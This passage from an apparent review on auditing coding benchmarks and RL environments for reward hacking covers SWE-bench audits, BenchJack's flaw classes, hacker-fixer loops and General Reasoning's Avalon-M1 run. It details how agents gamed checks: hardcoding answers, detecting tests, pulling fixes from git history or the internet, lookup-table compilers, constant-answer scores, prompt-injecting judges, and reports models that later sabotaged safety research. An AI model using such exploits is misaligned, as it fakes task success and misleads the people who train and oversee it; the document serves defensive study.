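3. A script compares the text of each passing patch with the reference solution, ignoring spaces and comments. If they match, the patch is a correct fix and doesn't count as an exploit.
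4. For the remaining patches, another model writes a program that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and notes which of them the issue describes. This program runs twice with the reference solution, to discard inputs whose results vary anyway, and once with each patch.
5. A patch counts as an exploit if its result differs from the reference solution's on any remaining input. A task with at least one exploit is hackable.

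With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attack agent, 25 of 127 patches passed their tests, covering 14 tasks. On three of those tasks, every passing patch was the correct fix, which left 11 hackable tasks (22.4%).

Some of the exploits handled only the exact case in the test. Others hardcoded the expected answer, or behaved correctly only when they detected a test running.

A patch that differs from the reference solution isn't necessarily wrong, since a bug can have several valid fixes. Rajan therefore also made a separate count of tasks where an exploit gave a different result on an input described in the issue, and found 4 (8.2%).

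### Why a rate needs the attacker's name

Rajan repeated the audit with a stronger attack agent, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and then ran that agent without showing it the reference solution. The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs:

| Attack agent | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input from the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, reference solution hidden | 32.0% | 10.2% |

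The tasks and their tests were the same in every row, so a hackability rate means little unless the auditor also reports which model attacked, what it could see and how many tries it had. Even repeated runs of the same attacker find exploits in different tasks. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28, 29 and 28 tasks in its three runs, and 35 different tasks across all three.

None of the rows matches the conditions of training, where an agent doesn't see the reference solution but may attempt a task many times. The sample is also small. Sonnet 4's rate comes from 11 hackable tasks out of 49, and in a larger sample of similar tasks it could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 36%. The tasks also came from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

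The audit method matters as much as the model. Rajan had Sonnet 5.5 attack each of 112 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer programming tasks, once without seeing the tests and once with them, and found exploits in 9. *Veritas* (2026) reports a simpler check, removing one piece of the reference solution and rerunning the tests. In 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks, the incomplete solution still got full marks.

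Rajan tried a similar method, corrupting the correct outputs of 40 tasks with scientific answers. Five of the scoring programs accepted clearly wrong answers, and the attack agent had not hacked any of those five. An attack agent looks for a shortcut to the reward, so it may never try a nearly correct answer with one value out of range.

### Mistakes in the audit itself

When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the reference solution, 28 of its 91 passing patches (31%) were the correct fix, compared with only 6 of 141 when it could see the first 30 lines and was told to avoid them. If a bug is small, the shortest patch that passes the tests may well be the right one. The model may also have memorised some of these fixes, which have been public for years. Either way, an auditor who counted every passing patch as an exploit would wrongly conclude that sound tests were faulty. The first version of Rajan's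 audit made this mistake on three tasks and reported a rate of 28.6%.

Repairing the tests was harder than exploiting them. Rajan had Sonnet 4 write new tests to block the exploits, then ran each test on the reference solution. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) wrongly rejected the reference solution. Some had ordinary programming errors, such as importing a module from the wrong place, and one required the opposite of the behavior described in the function's documentation. Adding such a test to a training task would give the agent zero reward for a correct answer.

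Rajan also asked a model to judge, by reading alone, whether each new test blocked its exploit. A test does this only if the reference solution passes it and the exploit fails it. The model answered "blocks" 92 times, and running the tests could settle 61 of these verdicts. Of those 61, 30 were wrong, because 14 of the tests rejected the reference solution and 16 accepted both the reference solution and the exploit. Even after a filter had removed tests that rejected the reference solution, the model was wrong on 16 of 42 verdicts (38%). In the run without the filter, it rated 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

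The audit software also had two ordinary bugs, neither of which produced an error message. The repair program read its exploits from a file that a later run had overwritten, so in three of the four repair runs, 19 of the 20 tests had targets other than the exploits Rajan had confirmed. Another script dropped the parts of a patch that didn't fit and tested the rest.

To check the flagged tasks, Rajan tested whether other agents found them unusually easy, using 134 public submissions to the benchmark. The submissions passed the 14 tasks flagged in the first version 14.1 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. But random sets of flags produced a gap that large 8% of the time, and removing the three false alarms reduced the original gap to 7.6 points.

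Sonnet 5.5's flags gave a much larger gap of 28.6 points, mostly because the tasks it could hack were ones that models can pass at all. After allowing for this and combining three attack runs, Rajan still found a modest effect of hackability (p = 0.014). The comparison can support an audit only if the exploits have already been confirmed.

### Wrong fixes in released training data

A hackable task does harm only if an agent submits a wrong patch that passes the tests. Rajan therefore examined patches from two training datasets that developers had released, in which attempts had been selected partly by their test results.

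SWE-smith's developers trained a coding agent on 5,016 recorded attempts, each kept because its patch passed the tests. Rajan compared one patch per task with the reference solution, using only patches whose text differed from it, and got usable results for 873. Of these, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference solution on some input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on an input described in the issue.

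A model then compared each of those 169 patches with the issue and the reference solution, using fixed written criteria. It classified 60 as wrong fixes (6.9% of the 873), 91 as harmless and 18 as undecided. Some of the harmless patches, for example, only changed the order of some results. A second model, without access to these verdicts, classified 56 of the 60 and another 32 as wrong. The rate is therefore 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if either is enough.

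In R2E-Gym's training data, the same procedure found 26 wrong fixes among 485 patches (5.4%), and the second model agreed on 25.

These figures depend on models' judgements, and no person labelled any of the cases. But the judge could only dismiss differences that execution had already found. Unlike the judge of the repair tests, it couldn't invent one. Both rates also leave out patches identical to the reference solution, so the rates among all kept patches would be slightly lower. Rajan chose 12 of SWE-smith's projects and 5 of R2E-Gym's, so neither sample was random.

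The reference solution can also be wrong. In 15 of SWE-smith's harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference solution. Comparing a patch with the reference solution can show that they differ, but someone still has to read the issue to know which is right.

A later check of Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces found 9 wrong fixes among 384 rewarded attempts (2.3%). Two of the nine came from tasks whose tests covered only unrelated work that the maintainers had included in the same change. In those tasks, an agent could ignore the issue and still earn the reward.

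Even a small share could matter. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that 1% of reward-hacking examples (ones that earn a reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring) in the initial training data was enough for the behaviour to return during later reinforcement learning. This result compares only loosely with Rajan's figures, because many wrong fixes are just incomplete attempts. Seven of the nine wrong fixes in Open-SWE-Traces solved only part of the problem or broke something else.

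### Flaws in how an evaluation is built

Rajan's attack agent tried to satisfy each task's own tests with a wrong patch. An agent may also be able to interfere with the program that runs the tests, which all the tasks in a benchmark often share. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built a tool called BenchJack to look for weaknesses of both kinds. From past incidents, they identified eight classes of flaw:

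| Class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the scoring program share an environment, so the agent can interfere with the scoring |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution |
| Remote code execution | The scoring program runs code that the agent supplied |
| Prompt injection | Text in the agent's output manipulates a model that acts as judge |
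| Weak string matching | An answer can score by containing the expected words |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The program checks something easier than the task |
| Trusting untrusted output | The program relies on results that the agent could have altered |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than it needs |

BenchJack directs a coding agent through three stages. The agent first maps how the evaluation works, especially where the scoring program handles data that the tested agent controls. It then scans for the eight classes, with help from programs that search the code for risky patterns. Finally, it builds an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official procedure, using only information and actions available to an agent taking the test.

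BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks. Its exploits earned nearly perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving any tasks. The flaws vary a lot in importance, and some can't be exploited on their own. Most affect either one task or a whole benchmark.

SWE-bench Verified is one of the nine benchmarks on which BenchJack hacked almost all tasks, while Rajan's attack agents hacked between 22% and 58% of a sample. The results are compatible because BenchJack's exploit altered the test results for every task at once, whatever the tests checked. Fixing both that flaw and the weak tests would take two separate changes, isolating the scoring program and improving each task's tests.

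Wang and colleagues then had another agent patch the flaws. The original exploits mostly stopped working, but when BenchJack searched again, its success rate fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. On the four better-designed benchmarks they chose for further work, three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of hackable tasks below 10%, and to zero on two. The researchers concluded that some of the others needed to be redesigned, because the agent and the scoring program ran in the same process.

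Developers now use attack agents on training environments too. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi first cleared its coding tasks of leftover files that could reveal solutions, then ran an attack agent on the tasks and fixed the weaknesses it found. Xiaomi repeated this until the agent could no longer hack any environment. The agent kept finding new weaknesses over these rounds, including many that Xiaomi had not seen in earlier training. Hacking still appeared during training, in under 2% of attempts.

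### A hacker, a fixer and a solver

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 command-line tasks for AI agents. They told three leading models to pass each task's checks without doing the work, and gave them the task description but not the code of the checks. Another model classified 75% of the 4,848 passing attempts as hacks. These hacks came from 323 tasks, or 16% of those audited.

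The researchers read the hacks in the first 49 of those tasks and found no false alarms. The error rate could still be as high as about 6%, but this judge's record is much better than that of Rajan's judge. It probably had an easier job, because it could read what an agent had done, while Rajan's judge had to predict the result of a test that nobody had run.

The audit of 1,968 tasks included Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the models hacked 13 of 89 tasks (15%). BenchJack, which could read the scoring code, hacked nearly all of what appear to be the same 89 tasks. The hack rate of an attacker that can't read the scoring code is therefore a poor guide to how secure the tasks are.

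Zhong and colleagues repair tasks using three agents in a loop. A hacker looks for an exploit, a fixer changes the checks to block it, and a solver attempts the task honestly. The fixer's change stays only if the solver still passes. The loop repeats until the hacker fails or the loop reaches its round limit.

The solver is there to catch repairs that reject correct work, which was the most common fault in Rajan's new tests. In one experiment, the researchers saved computing time by running the reference solution instead of a solver. The fixer then blocked a legitimate programming technique that the reference solution did not use. Checking a repair against the reference solution is therefore necessary but not enough.

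They also let the hacker read the checks' code, so that a fairly weak model could find flaws that a stronger one might later find without seeing the code. On KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors, the loop reduced a stronger model's hacking success rate from 76% to 0%. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, it reduced the rate only from 39% to 17%. When the stronger model was given descriptions of known exploits, it still succeeded in 39% of attempts on Terminal-Bench, compared with 50% before the repairs. KernelBench's tasks all use the same scoring program, so one repair can protect them all, whereas Terminal-Bench's checks differ from task to task.

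A follow-up, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), adds a judge that separates hacks from legitimate solutions before the fixer changes anything. According to Rajan, it reduced Claude Opus 5's success rate at hacking Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%.

### Whether flawed tasks harm training

Zhang ran a direct experiment on the harm from weak tests, and registered the design and criteria before seeing the results. The experiment compared two groups of five training runs. Each run trained a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on the same 250 short Python tasks for 400 steps. One group's reward came from the original tests, about three per task, and the other's came from about a hundred additional tests per task.

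On new tasks, the group with the stronger tests finished 0.20 percentage points ahead (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74), well within the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable difference. The original tests did reward wrong programs. A detailed review found real errors in 48% of the 2,821 rewarded attempts that failed the additional tests. But the untrained model already wrote many of the same wrong programs, and their share of the rewarded attempts didn't grow during training.

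The 0.20-point result is less reassuring than it sounds because both groups improved by only about two points overall. A loss of 0.75 points, near the top of the interval, would be roughly a third of that improvement. Zhang limits the conclusion to small models and short training, though two other small models also showed no increase in rewarded errors over 800 steps.

Liu and colleagues found a larger effect on realistic repository tasks. They took 4,889 tasks whose tests had accepted a plausible but wrong patch and strengthened those tests. They then trained one 4-billion-parameter model on the original tasks and another on the strengthened versions. The model trained with stronger tests solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps. The other never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps, even though it appeared to master its training tasks faster.

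Every task in Liu and colleagues' comparison had weak tests, whereas Zhang found measurable leaks in only 77 of the 250 training tasks. This may explain part of the difference between their results, along with the larger model and harder tasks. The size of the effect is uncertain because most of Liu and colleagues' comparisons used a single training run per condition.

Both experiments measured how well the models programmed. A more serious worry is that a model rewarded for cheating may behave badly in other situations. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the main evidence, which comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025). Models that learned reward hacking in vulnerable coding environments, including some environments from production training, later sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious actors and reasoned about harmful goals.

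Jose and Stastny reproduced this kind of effect with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and gave the model hints about how to cheat. The model became more likely to misbehave in unrelated evaluations, for example by framing a colleague for misconduct, but only in runs where it learned to cheat.

When the instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still learned to cheat, but it behaved about as well elsewhere as models that hadn't learned to cheat. The wider misbehaviour therefore seems to depend on the model treating its action as a violation, not just on being rewarded for wrong code. This could be why Zhang's result doesn't conflict with that of MacDiarmid and colleagues, since most of the wrong programs in Zhang's experiment looked like honest attempts with mistakes.

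A model told not to cheat may still learn to cheat. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in hackable coding environments. The model's hacking rate on one set of new tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Versions first trained to follow written principles, including a rule against gaming evaluations, also learned to hack.

An auditor with limited time should probably first repair flaws that let an agent detect or tamper with the tests, and then flaws that only let an incomplete fix pass. The evidence for this order is indirect because none of these experiments compared the two kinds of flaw in otherwise identical training.

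## A training run on 147 environments: faults the first audit missed

Rajan, Wang and Zhong audited tasks that other people had built. The company General Reasoning kept auditing its own environments while a model trained in them, and *Avalon-M1* describes what it found. The model has 120 billion parameters and works as a small organisation, in which one agent hires up to eight others and they share files and a message board. It trained in 147 environments, whose tasks included repairing software, writing programs from scratch, forecasting and chemistry. The company had audited these environments before launch, but its engineers merged 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories during the run.

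Many of the 305 fixes repaired ordinary bugs, so they don't represent 305 exploits. The table shows how many environments needed at least one fix for each main type of fault. Some environments count in several rows.

| Fault | Environments |
|---|---|
| The environment returned the reference answer, or part of it, to the agent | 60 |
| Attempts died because of crashes, stalls or resource limits | 49 |
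| The scoring was wrong or the task was broken | 34 |
| Checks blocked honest work, or results stayed hidden | 23 |
| Giving one constant answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| A program supposedly written from scratch passed its work to an existing one | 15 |
| The agent could recover the solution from its surroundings | 14 |
| The reward favoured passive play or needless actions | 11 |
| A submission looked up stored answers | 2 |

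### What the recurring audit checked

General Reasoning ran an audit round every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 attempts. A program first reduced each attempt to a record of its tool results, rewards, errors and reason for ending.

Some checks looked for violations of rules that every attempt should obey, such as having only one final result and a finite reward. *Avalon-M1* calls these rules run-wide invariants. Unlike hidden invariants, they are intended. The engineers also tracked health rates, meaning how often an attempt was lost because the environment or the machines failed.

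Another check searched the agents' commands and the environment's replies for signatures of known exploits, so it could find only what somebody had thought to look for. The exploits included reading the scoring program's files, looking in the version history for later changes, and downloading from code-hosting sites.

The remaining checks needed no such list. If many attempts end with exactly the same score, they probably share a trick, because honest attempts at a hard task tend to fail in different places. The engineers also took the three best attempts in each environment, rebuilt the submitted work from the record of edits, and examined what it did. With 147 environments, that is at most 441 attempts per round. This sample is efficient because exploits that outscore honest work rank near the top, but it can miss exploits that earn a middling reward.

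The engineers confirmed every finding in the raw logs before changing anything. They concluded that reviewing the model's attempts during training is the most thorough audit, since they first found many types of fault there and not in code review. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how many of the faults a better first audit would have caught. A short script would probably have caught several of them.

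### Answers in feedback and in version history

The most common fault, found in 60 environments, was that the agent received some form of the reference answer through feedback, error messages or extra data attached to a tool's result. In SWE-rebench V2, a collection of software-repair tasks, every failed submission returned the names of the hidden tests and whether each had passed. The repaired environments report only correctness, scores and counts. An auditor could check for this fault before training by planting a distinctive string in each reference answer, running a few attempts, and searching everything the agent receives for that string.

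Other solutions were in the version history. Most software projects keep this history in Git, which stores each set of changes as a commit. A repository copied for a repair task can include commits made after the task's starting point, including the fix. General Reasoning found the fix in the histories of two public collections, SWE-Gym and OpenSWE. A third, SWE-smith, had inserted each bug as an uncommitted change, so one ordinary Git command would show the bug and another would undo it. The engineers now rebuild each repository so that an agent can't reach anything after the task's starting commit.

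As with CoinRun's coin, testing on fresh tasks from the same source doesn't expose this shortcut.

A language model may also already know the answer from its earlier training on text. In an environment for betting on cricket, the agents won 61.8% of their bets, although the market's odds implied 57.5%. This is consistent with the model remembering some results, though skill or luck could also have contributed. For a simulator of catastrophe insurance, the engineers altered historical storms slightly so that the model couldn't recognise the season.

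### Closing one route can open another

After the engineers had cleaned the histories in OpenSWE, they audited 66 new attempts. In 24 of them, the agents had downloaded the project or its fix from the internet. Those attempts had an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the other 42. Together, the 66 attempts earned

24 × 0.58 + 42 × 0.05 = 13.9 + 2.1 = 16.0

so about 87% of the reward went to agents that had fetched the answer. Someone who checked only that the histories were clean would have declared the problem solved. In SWE-rebench V2, downloads likewise accounted for 11 of the 19 attempts that earned full reward.

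At least one other developer has had the same experience. It removed the links and branches that led to later commits, and late in training its agents began to reconnect to the code's original host or download the project again.

Cutting off the network would end this, but many tasks need it to install other software. General Reasoning therefore wrote rules for each environment about which sites and pages an agent may reach, and enforced them outside the container, where the agent can't change them. The rules have to depend on the task as well as the site, because a public library of software packages is harmless in most tasks but not when it offers a later version of the project the agent is repairing.

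The same thing happened in environments where agents had to build a large program from scratch in a particular language. One submission was supposed to be a database server written in Rust, but it only started another server written in Python. A safeguard should have prevented this, but it had never worked in those containers, and the scoring program ran without it and gave no warning. Agents in related environments copied an existing library under a new name or used a standard tool for the hard part.

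Blocking each trick separately would have taken a long time. The engineers instead wrote down the property they wanted, that the program is new code in the required language, and checked the source and the build for it before running anything. An auditor should also break each rule on purpose to test that its safeguard works. Doing this once before launch would have shown that the safeguard for the Rust programs wasn't running.

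### A lookup table that passed the designers' own check

In another environment, agents had to write a C compiler. The container included the test programs and gcc, an existing C compiler, by design. The environment used parts of gcc to finish the compilation. An agent could therefore run gcc on every test program, store the outputs, and submit a "compiler" that only looked them up.

The designers had expected this, so they also scored each submission on copies of the test programs with renamed variables and different spacing. But one agent built a table that ignored names, comments and spacing when identifying a program. The table matched all 518 altered programs, and the agent scored 1,247, more than four times the best honest score of 289.

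The designers' check was an intervention test, but it changed only details that the table ignored. When the engineers also rewrote numbers in other forms and added redundant brackets and empty statements, the table failed on 98.6% of the programs. A more sophisticated table could undo those changes as well, so *Avalon-M1* recommends generating new test programs for every build. New programs help here because the table contains memorised answers, whereas new levels do not help in the corridor example.

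### What one constant answer can earn

Sixteen environments had a high constant-answer floor, which is the score an agent earns by giving the same answer to every case. In one of them, agents wrote a graphics driver that had to compile shaders, the small programs that control how a scene is drawn, and reject invalid ones. Rejection was the right result in 93% of the compile cases the agents could see.

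The three best submissions scored between 0.71 and 0.76. About 80% of each score, or roughly 0.6, came from a compile function that always failed. The best honest driver scored 0.37.

For example, suppose a test has 1,000 shaders, 930 invalid and 70 valid. A driver that rejects everything is right 930 times and scores 93%. A working driver that accepts 60 of the valid shaders and rejects 800 of the invalid ones is right 860 times and scores 86%. Training on this score would favour the first driver, even though it can't compile anything.

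One repair that General Reasoning used for such cases is a statistic called Youden's J:

J = share of valid cases accepted + share of invalid cases rejected − 1

The two invented drivers now score very differently:

| Driver | Valid accepted | Invalid rejected | Plain score | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0 of 70 | 930 of 930 | 93% | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Honest | 60 of 70 | 800 of 930 | 86% | 0.857 + 0.860 − 1 = 0.72 |

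Guessing doesn't help either, because a driver that accepts a random share q of all shaders has an expected J of q + (1 − q) − 1, which is zero for any q.

Other repairs that look similar can still reward guessing. An environment for testing cryptographic code multiplied the two shares instead of adding them. A constant answer then earns nothing because one share is zero, but a coin flip earns 0.5 × 0.5, or a quarter of the available score. General Reasoning calculated that a guesser would have scored about 12,200, eight times the score of a partly complete reference program.

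Youden's J can have the same weakness if a designer calculates it on very small groups and replaces negative values with zero. With one valid and one invalid case, a coin-flipper gets both right a quarter of the time (J = 1), both wrong a quarter of the time (J = −1), and one right otherwise (J = 0). The average J is zero, but replacing the negative values raises it to 0.25. Calculating J once over all the cases avoids most of this inflation.

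Checking for clusters of identical scores can reveal a floor after agents have discovered it. In one environment, agents wrote an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs. Printing "error" for every input scored 28.74, about three quarters of the best honest result, and 53 of 225 attempts got exactly that score.

A floor is also easy to find before training, because the auditor only has to submit a few useless programs and check their scores. General Reasoning added tests that require a score of about zero for programs that always pass, always fail, print nothing or repeat one answer. The list should include a program that returns its input. In a chemistry task, agents had to propose the ingredients for making a given molecule, and the score measured how similar their proposal was to the true ingredients. Submitting the molecule itself scored 0.67, while honest wrong answers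 averaged between 0.37 and 0.59.

### Crashes that count as wrong answers

Developers can drop or repeat an attempt that crashes. But if the environment scores it zero, training treats the crash as a wrong answer. *Avalon-M1* warns that such zeros tend to depend on what the agent was doing, so they bias training instead of just adding noise.

For example, suppose 30% of careful attempts run so many tests that they exceed a memory limit and score zero, and the rest succeed 80% of the time. Careless attempts never exceed the limit and succeed 60% of the time. Careful attempts then score 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 on average, less than the 0.60 for careless ones, so the agent learns not to test its work. The memory limit is a hidden invariant, although it would not usually be called an exploit.

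In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W describes a similar case from experience training production models. A simulated sales database returns old data when it is busy. The agent acts sensibly on the old data, loses reward, and learns to avoid the correct procedure. Auriel W suggests that if the environment causes more than 5% of attempts to fail, the developer should repair it before looking for faults in the model. This rule of thumb is useful, but a lower rate isn't necessarily safe. If only a tenth of the attempts in the invented example were careful, 3% of all attempts would crash.

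Stricter checks can cause this kind of fault too. In 23 of General Reasoning's environments, checks had blocked legitimate programs or agents hadn't received results they should have. The engineers therefore recommend first running a new check on real attempts in a mode that only reports what it would have blocked.

### Xiaomi's screening before training

As described earlier, Xiaomi ran attack agents on its coding tasks in rounds until they found no more exploits. *MiMo-V2.6* also describes a check with ordinary agents. A coding agent attempts each task four times, and an auditing agent receives the task, the tests, the reference solution and all four attempts. The auditing agent writes down what a correct solution requires, judges each attempt, and compares its verdict with the reward. A rewarded attempt it considers wrong suggests that the tests are too weak, and a rejected attempt it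 considers right suggests that they are too strict. Xiaomi also ran the tests eight times on the old code and on the reference solution to find tests whose results vary.

During training, Xiaomi continued to review attempts, and a grading model examined many of them as they came in. When the grader confirmed that an attempt had used a leaked answer, it reset the reward to zero. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at a task pass, and the grader catches one of them cheating:

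| | Average reward | Advantage of the caught attempt | Advantage of the other passing attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 4/16 = 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| After the correction | 3/16 = 0.19 | −0.19 | 0.81 |

(Xiaomi then adjusts these numbers for the quality of each solution.) Training now discourages the exploit that the grader caught. But if the grader missed cheating in another passing attempt, that attempt's advantage has risen from 0.75 to 0.81. The correction could therefore encourage undetected exploits, which is a reason to repair the environment as well.

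The earlier figure of under 2% for hacking during training includes only confirmed cases, so the true share could be higher. A training step contained 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts each, so 2% of a step would be about 500 attempts.

The grader also affected behaviour that an attack agent might not report as an exploit. Agents trained without it increasingly wrote code that hid errors, loosened checks or added speculative alternatives, all of which can help a patch pass its tests. Agents trained with it tended to write smaller, more precise patches.

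### How many of the released tasks leaked

Xiaomi released about 7,000 of its tasks, including roughly 3,000 coding tasks. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, the company had removed all commits after the starting point from every task's history.

General Reasoning used MiMo coding tasks in its own run and found that 519 of 2,698 (19%) still had the finished implementation on the repository's main branch. But *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two thirds of the released environments had leaks in their Git logs.

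The higher figure, two thirds, almost certainly refers to the coding tasks alone. Two thirds of all 7,000 tasks would be about 4,700, but only around 4,000 are coding or security tasks. The rest are office work and web design, where a project's history is unlikely to contain an answer. Two thirds of the 2,698 coding tasks is about 1,800, so the two accounts still differ by nearly 1,300 tasks.

They probably counted different things. General Reasoning counted only one fault, an implementation left on the main branch. A log can also contain later commits on other branches, or descriptions of the fix without its code. If the higher count includes such cases, both figures could be right. CMLKevin and Sun state theirs in one sentence, without defining it or giving the number of tasks. Just before that sentence, they link to an article by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, on reward hacking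 in MiMo. The figure may come from that article. The 19% is better documented, so it is safer to use, as a minimum.

Either figure is hard to reconcile with Xiaomi's description of its screening. The company may have packaged the released tasks separately from the ones it had cleaned, or the cleaning may have failed on some of them. If the leaks were also present in Xiaomi's own run, the model's attempts may have revealed little about them. Xiaomi had already used corrected examples of the model's own cheating to teach it not to look for published fixes. This training is good for the model's behaviour, but it makes the model less useful for finding leaks.

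A script could have checked for this without a model, by listing every commit reachable in each repository and rejecting tasks with commits later than the starting point.

The leaks also make one of Xiaomi's results harder to interpret. The company trained a small model on the released coding tasks, and the model's score rose from 61.1% to 66.2% on SWE-bench Verified and from 51.6% to 59.9% on an in-house test. The in-house test follows the same distribution as the training tasks. If it contains the same leaks, they could explain part of the larger gain on that test.

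### Replaying known exploits after every change

Developers keep changing an environment after an audit, and a change can bring an old fault back. Software engineers guard against this with regression tests, which repeat the conditions of a past fault and check that it stays fixed. *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) applies the idea to exploits.

StoreBench is a simulated online clothing shop that an agent runs for between 30 days and a year. Profit makes up 70% of the score, reliable service 20% and attendance 10%. The developers audited 756 early attempts, searched the code for weaknesses, and found seven exploits. For example, the attendance score was the number of periods attended divided by the number played. An agent that quit after 5 of 60 periods scored 5/5 = 1 before the repair and 5/60 = 0.08 after it. Another fault gave full credit for any refund above a minimum,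 so the best policy was to refund about 80 cents of every dollar.

The audit also found two faults that harmed honest agents. In one, a rounding error made the payment system refuse full refunds but accept smaller ones. An agent trained there could have learned to underpay customers even without looking for an exploit.

Every fault now has its own test, which runs whenever someone changes the code. The developers also wrote several simple scripted shopkeepers. One ships every order and makes no other decisions, one follows a checklist, one uses better rules of thumb, and one tries all the known exploits. Before releasing a task, the developers require the exploiting script to score less than every honest one. On average it scores 0.04, compared with 0.46 to 0.76 for the honest scripts. A script that attends every period but does nothing scores 0.10, so the developers know the constant-answer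 floor is low.

These scripts can also reveal that a task rewards the wrong skill. In one planned task, shipping everything earned more than choosing sensibly, so the developers rebalanced it.

The score of 0.04 shows that the repairs work, but the script plays only exploits that the developers have closed, so it can't reveal new ones. Raghuvanshi and colleagues ran a more independent check, in which two simple search programs made 600 attempts at one task. The best attempt scored 0.40, well below the pass mark of 0.72. They also trained a language model for 1,080 attempts, and it improved mainly by shipping on time and handling returns. Both results are reassuring, but a single audit round in General Reasoning's run covered at least 10,000 attempts, so a long training run would test StoreBench's reward much more thoroughly.

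### A trial run in which the model labels its exploits

Auditing during training has the drawback that the model has already earned reward for an exploit by the time anyone finds it. In 2025, a researcher at MATS, an AI safety research programme, proposed holding a trial run first:

1. Tell the model that the purpose is to find faults in the task. Ask it to use any unintended exploit it notices, and to write the word "CHEAT" with an explanation each time.
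2. Train it with reinforcement learning under these instructions, so that it gets better at finding exploits.
3. Search its output for the label, check which exploits are real, and repair the environment.
4. Repeat until no new exploits appear, then start the real training with ordinary instructions.

The developer could also pay a small bonus for each real exploit and deduct a little for false reports.

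Unlike an ordinary attack agent, this model keeps learning from the reward, so it may find exploits that only a trained agent would. The labels make these exploits easy to collect. The instructions also permit the cheating, and in Jose and Stastny's experiments such permission limited how far bad behaviour spread to other situations. Even so, it seems wise to discard the trial model and start the real run from the original one.

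There is little direct evidence for the proposal. Its author reported that it worked in one environment, after very little testing, and had not tried it where people judge the answers. General Reasoning found that training exposed faults which code review had missed, which supports the general idea of a trial run, but its agents weren't told to label anything. The most helpful comparison would be between a labelled trial run and an attack agent on the same environments with the same amount of compute, but no one appears to have made it.

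The method also depends on the model recognising what it is doing. An agent that builds a table of stored answers must plan to do so, so it could probably label the trick. An agent that gradually learns to flatter its judges, or to test its work less because testing sometimes crashes, may never form a thought it could report. The model is also unlikely to label habits it had before the trial, since it has no reason to see them as exploits.

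## What the audit methods find and miss across the cases

Nobody has run all the audit methods on one environment, so a comparison has to draw on the eight cases. Their hidden regularities were the coin at the end of every CoinRun level, the cheese in the corner of the maze, the Pong opponent that follows the ball, the nearly fixed objects in simulated robot tasks, the sliding in Habitat, the simulated robot hand's missing physics, the coding tests that accept wrong answers, and the leaks and weak scoring in *Avalon-M1*'s 147 environments.

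In the table, "Found" means researchers used the method and it exposed the regularity or an agent's dependence on it. "Missed" means they used the method and the regularity stayed hidden. Both are documented results, while "Could" and "No" are inferences about whether the method would have worked.

| Method | CoinRun | Mazes | Pong | Robot tasks | Habitat | Robot hands | Coding tests | 147 environments |
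|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New levels from the same generator | Missed | Missed | No | Missed | Missed | Missed | No | No |
| Reading or logging the environment | Could | Could | Could | Could | Could | No | Could | Missed |
| Intervention test | Found | Found | Found | Found | Found | No | Could | Missed |
| Partial-input baseline | Could | Could | Could | Found | No | No | Could | Could |
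| Adversarial level search | Could | Could | No | Could | No | No | No | No |
| Reading the trained policy | Missed | Could | Found | Missed | No | No | No | No |
| Real robot or second simulator | No | No | No | Could | Found | Found | No | No |
| Attack agent | No | No | No | No | Could | No | Found | Could |
| Corrupted reference solutions | No | No | No | No | No | No | Found | Could |
| Review of training records | No | No | No | No | Could | No | Found | Found |

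Intervention tests have the most successes in the table, but those successes overstate how well the tests find unexpected regularities. Langosco's team had put the cheese in the corner, and they moved the coin because they already expected the agent to have learned a proxy. Other methods first revealed the regularities that surprised people. Delfosse's team noticed the role of Pong's opponent while reading a decision tree, Kadian's team noticed the sliding in Habitat after comparing the simulator with a robot, and General Reasoning found many of its faults in training records. Intervention tests then confirmed the suspicions about Pong and Habitat.

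Attack agents would probably have found nothing in CoinRun, the mazes or Pong, because an agent that follows the proxy in those environments also does the task during training. In CoinRun, for example, the agent collects the coin, so there is no cheating to detect.

Some of the "Could" entries are generous to the methods. The Procgen team's masked policy was a clue that the coin's position was fixed, but nobody followed it up. Adversarial search would have revealed this only if its edits could move the coin.

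The methods also differ in what an auditor needs to have:

| Method | Trained agent | Named variable | Reference solution | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New levels from the same generator | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reading or logging the environment | No | No | No | No |
| Intervention test | Yes | Yes | No | No |
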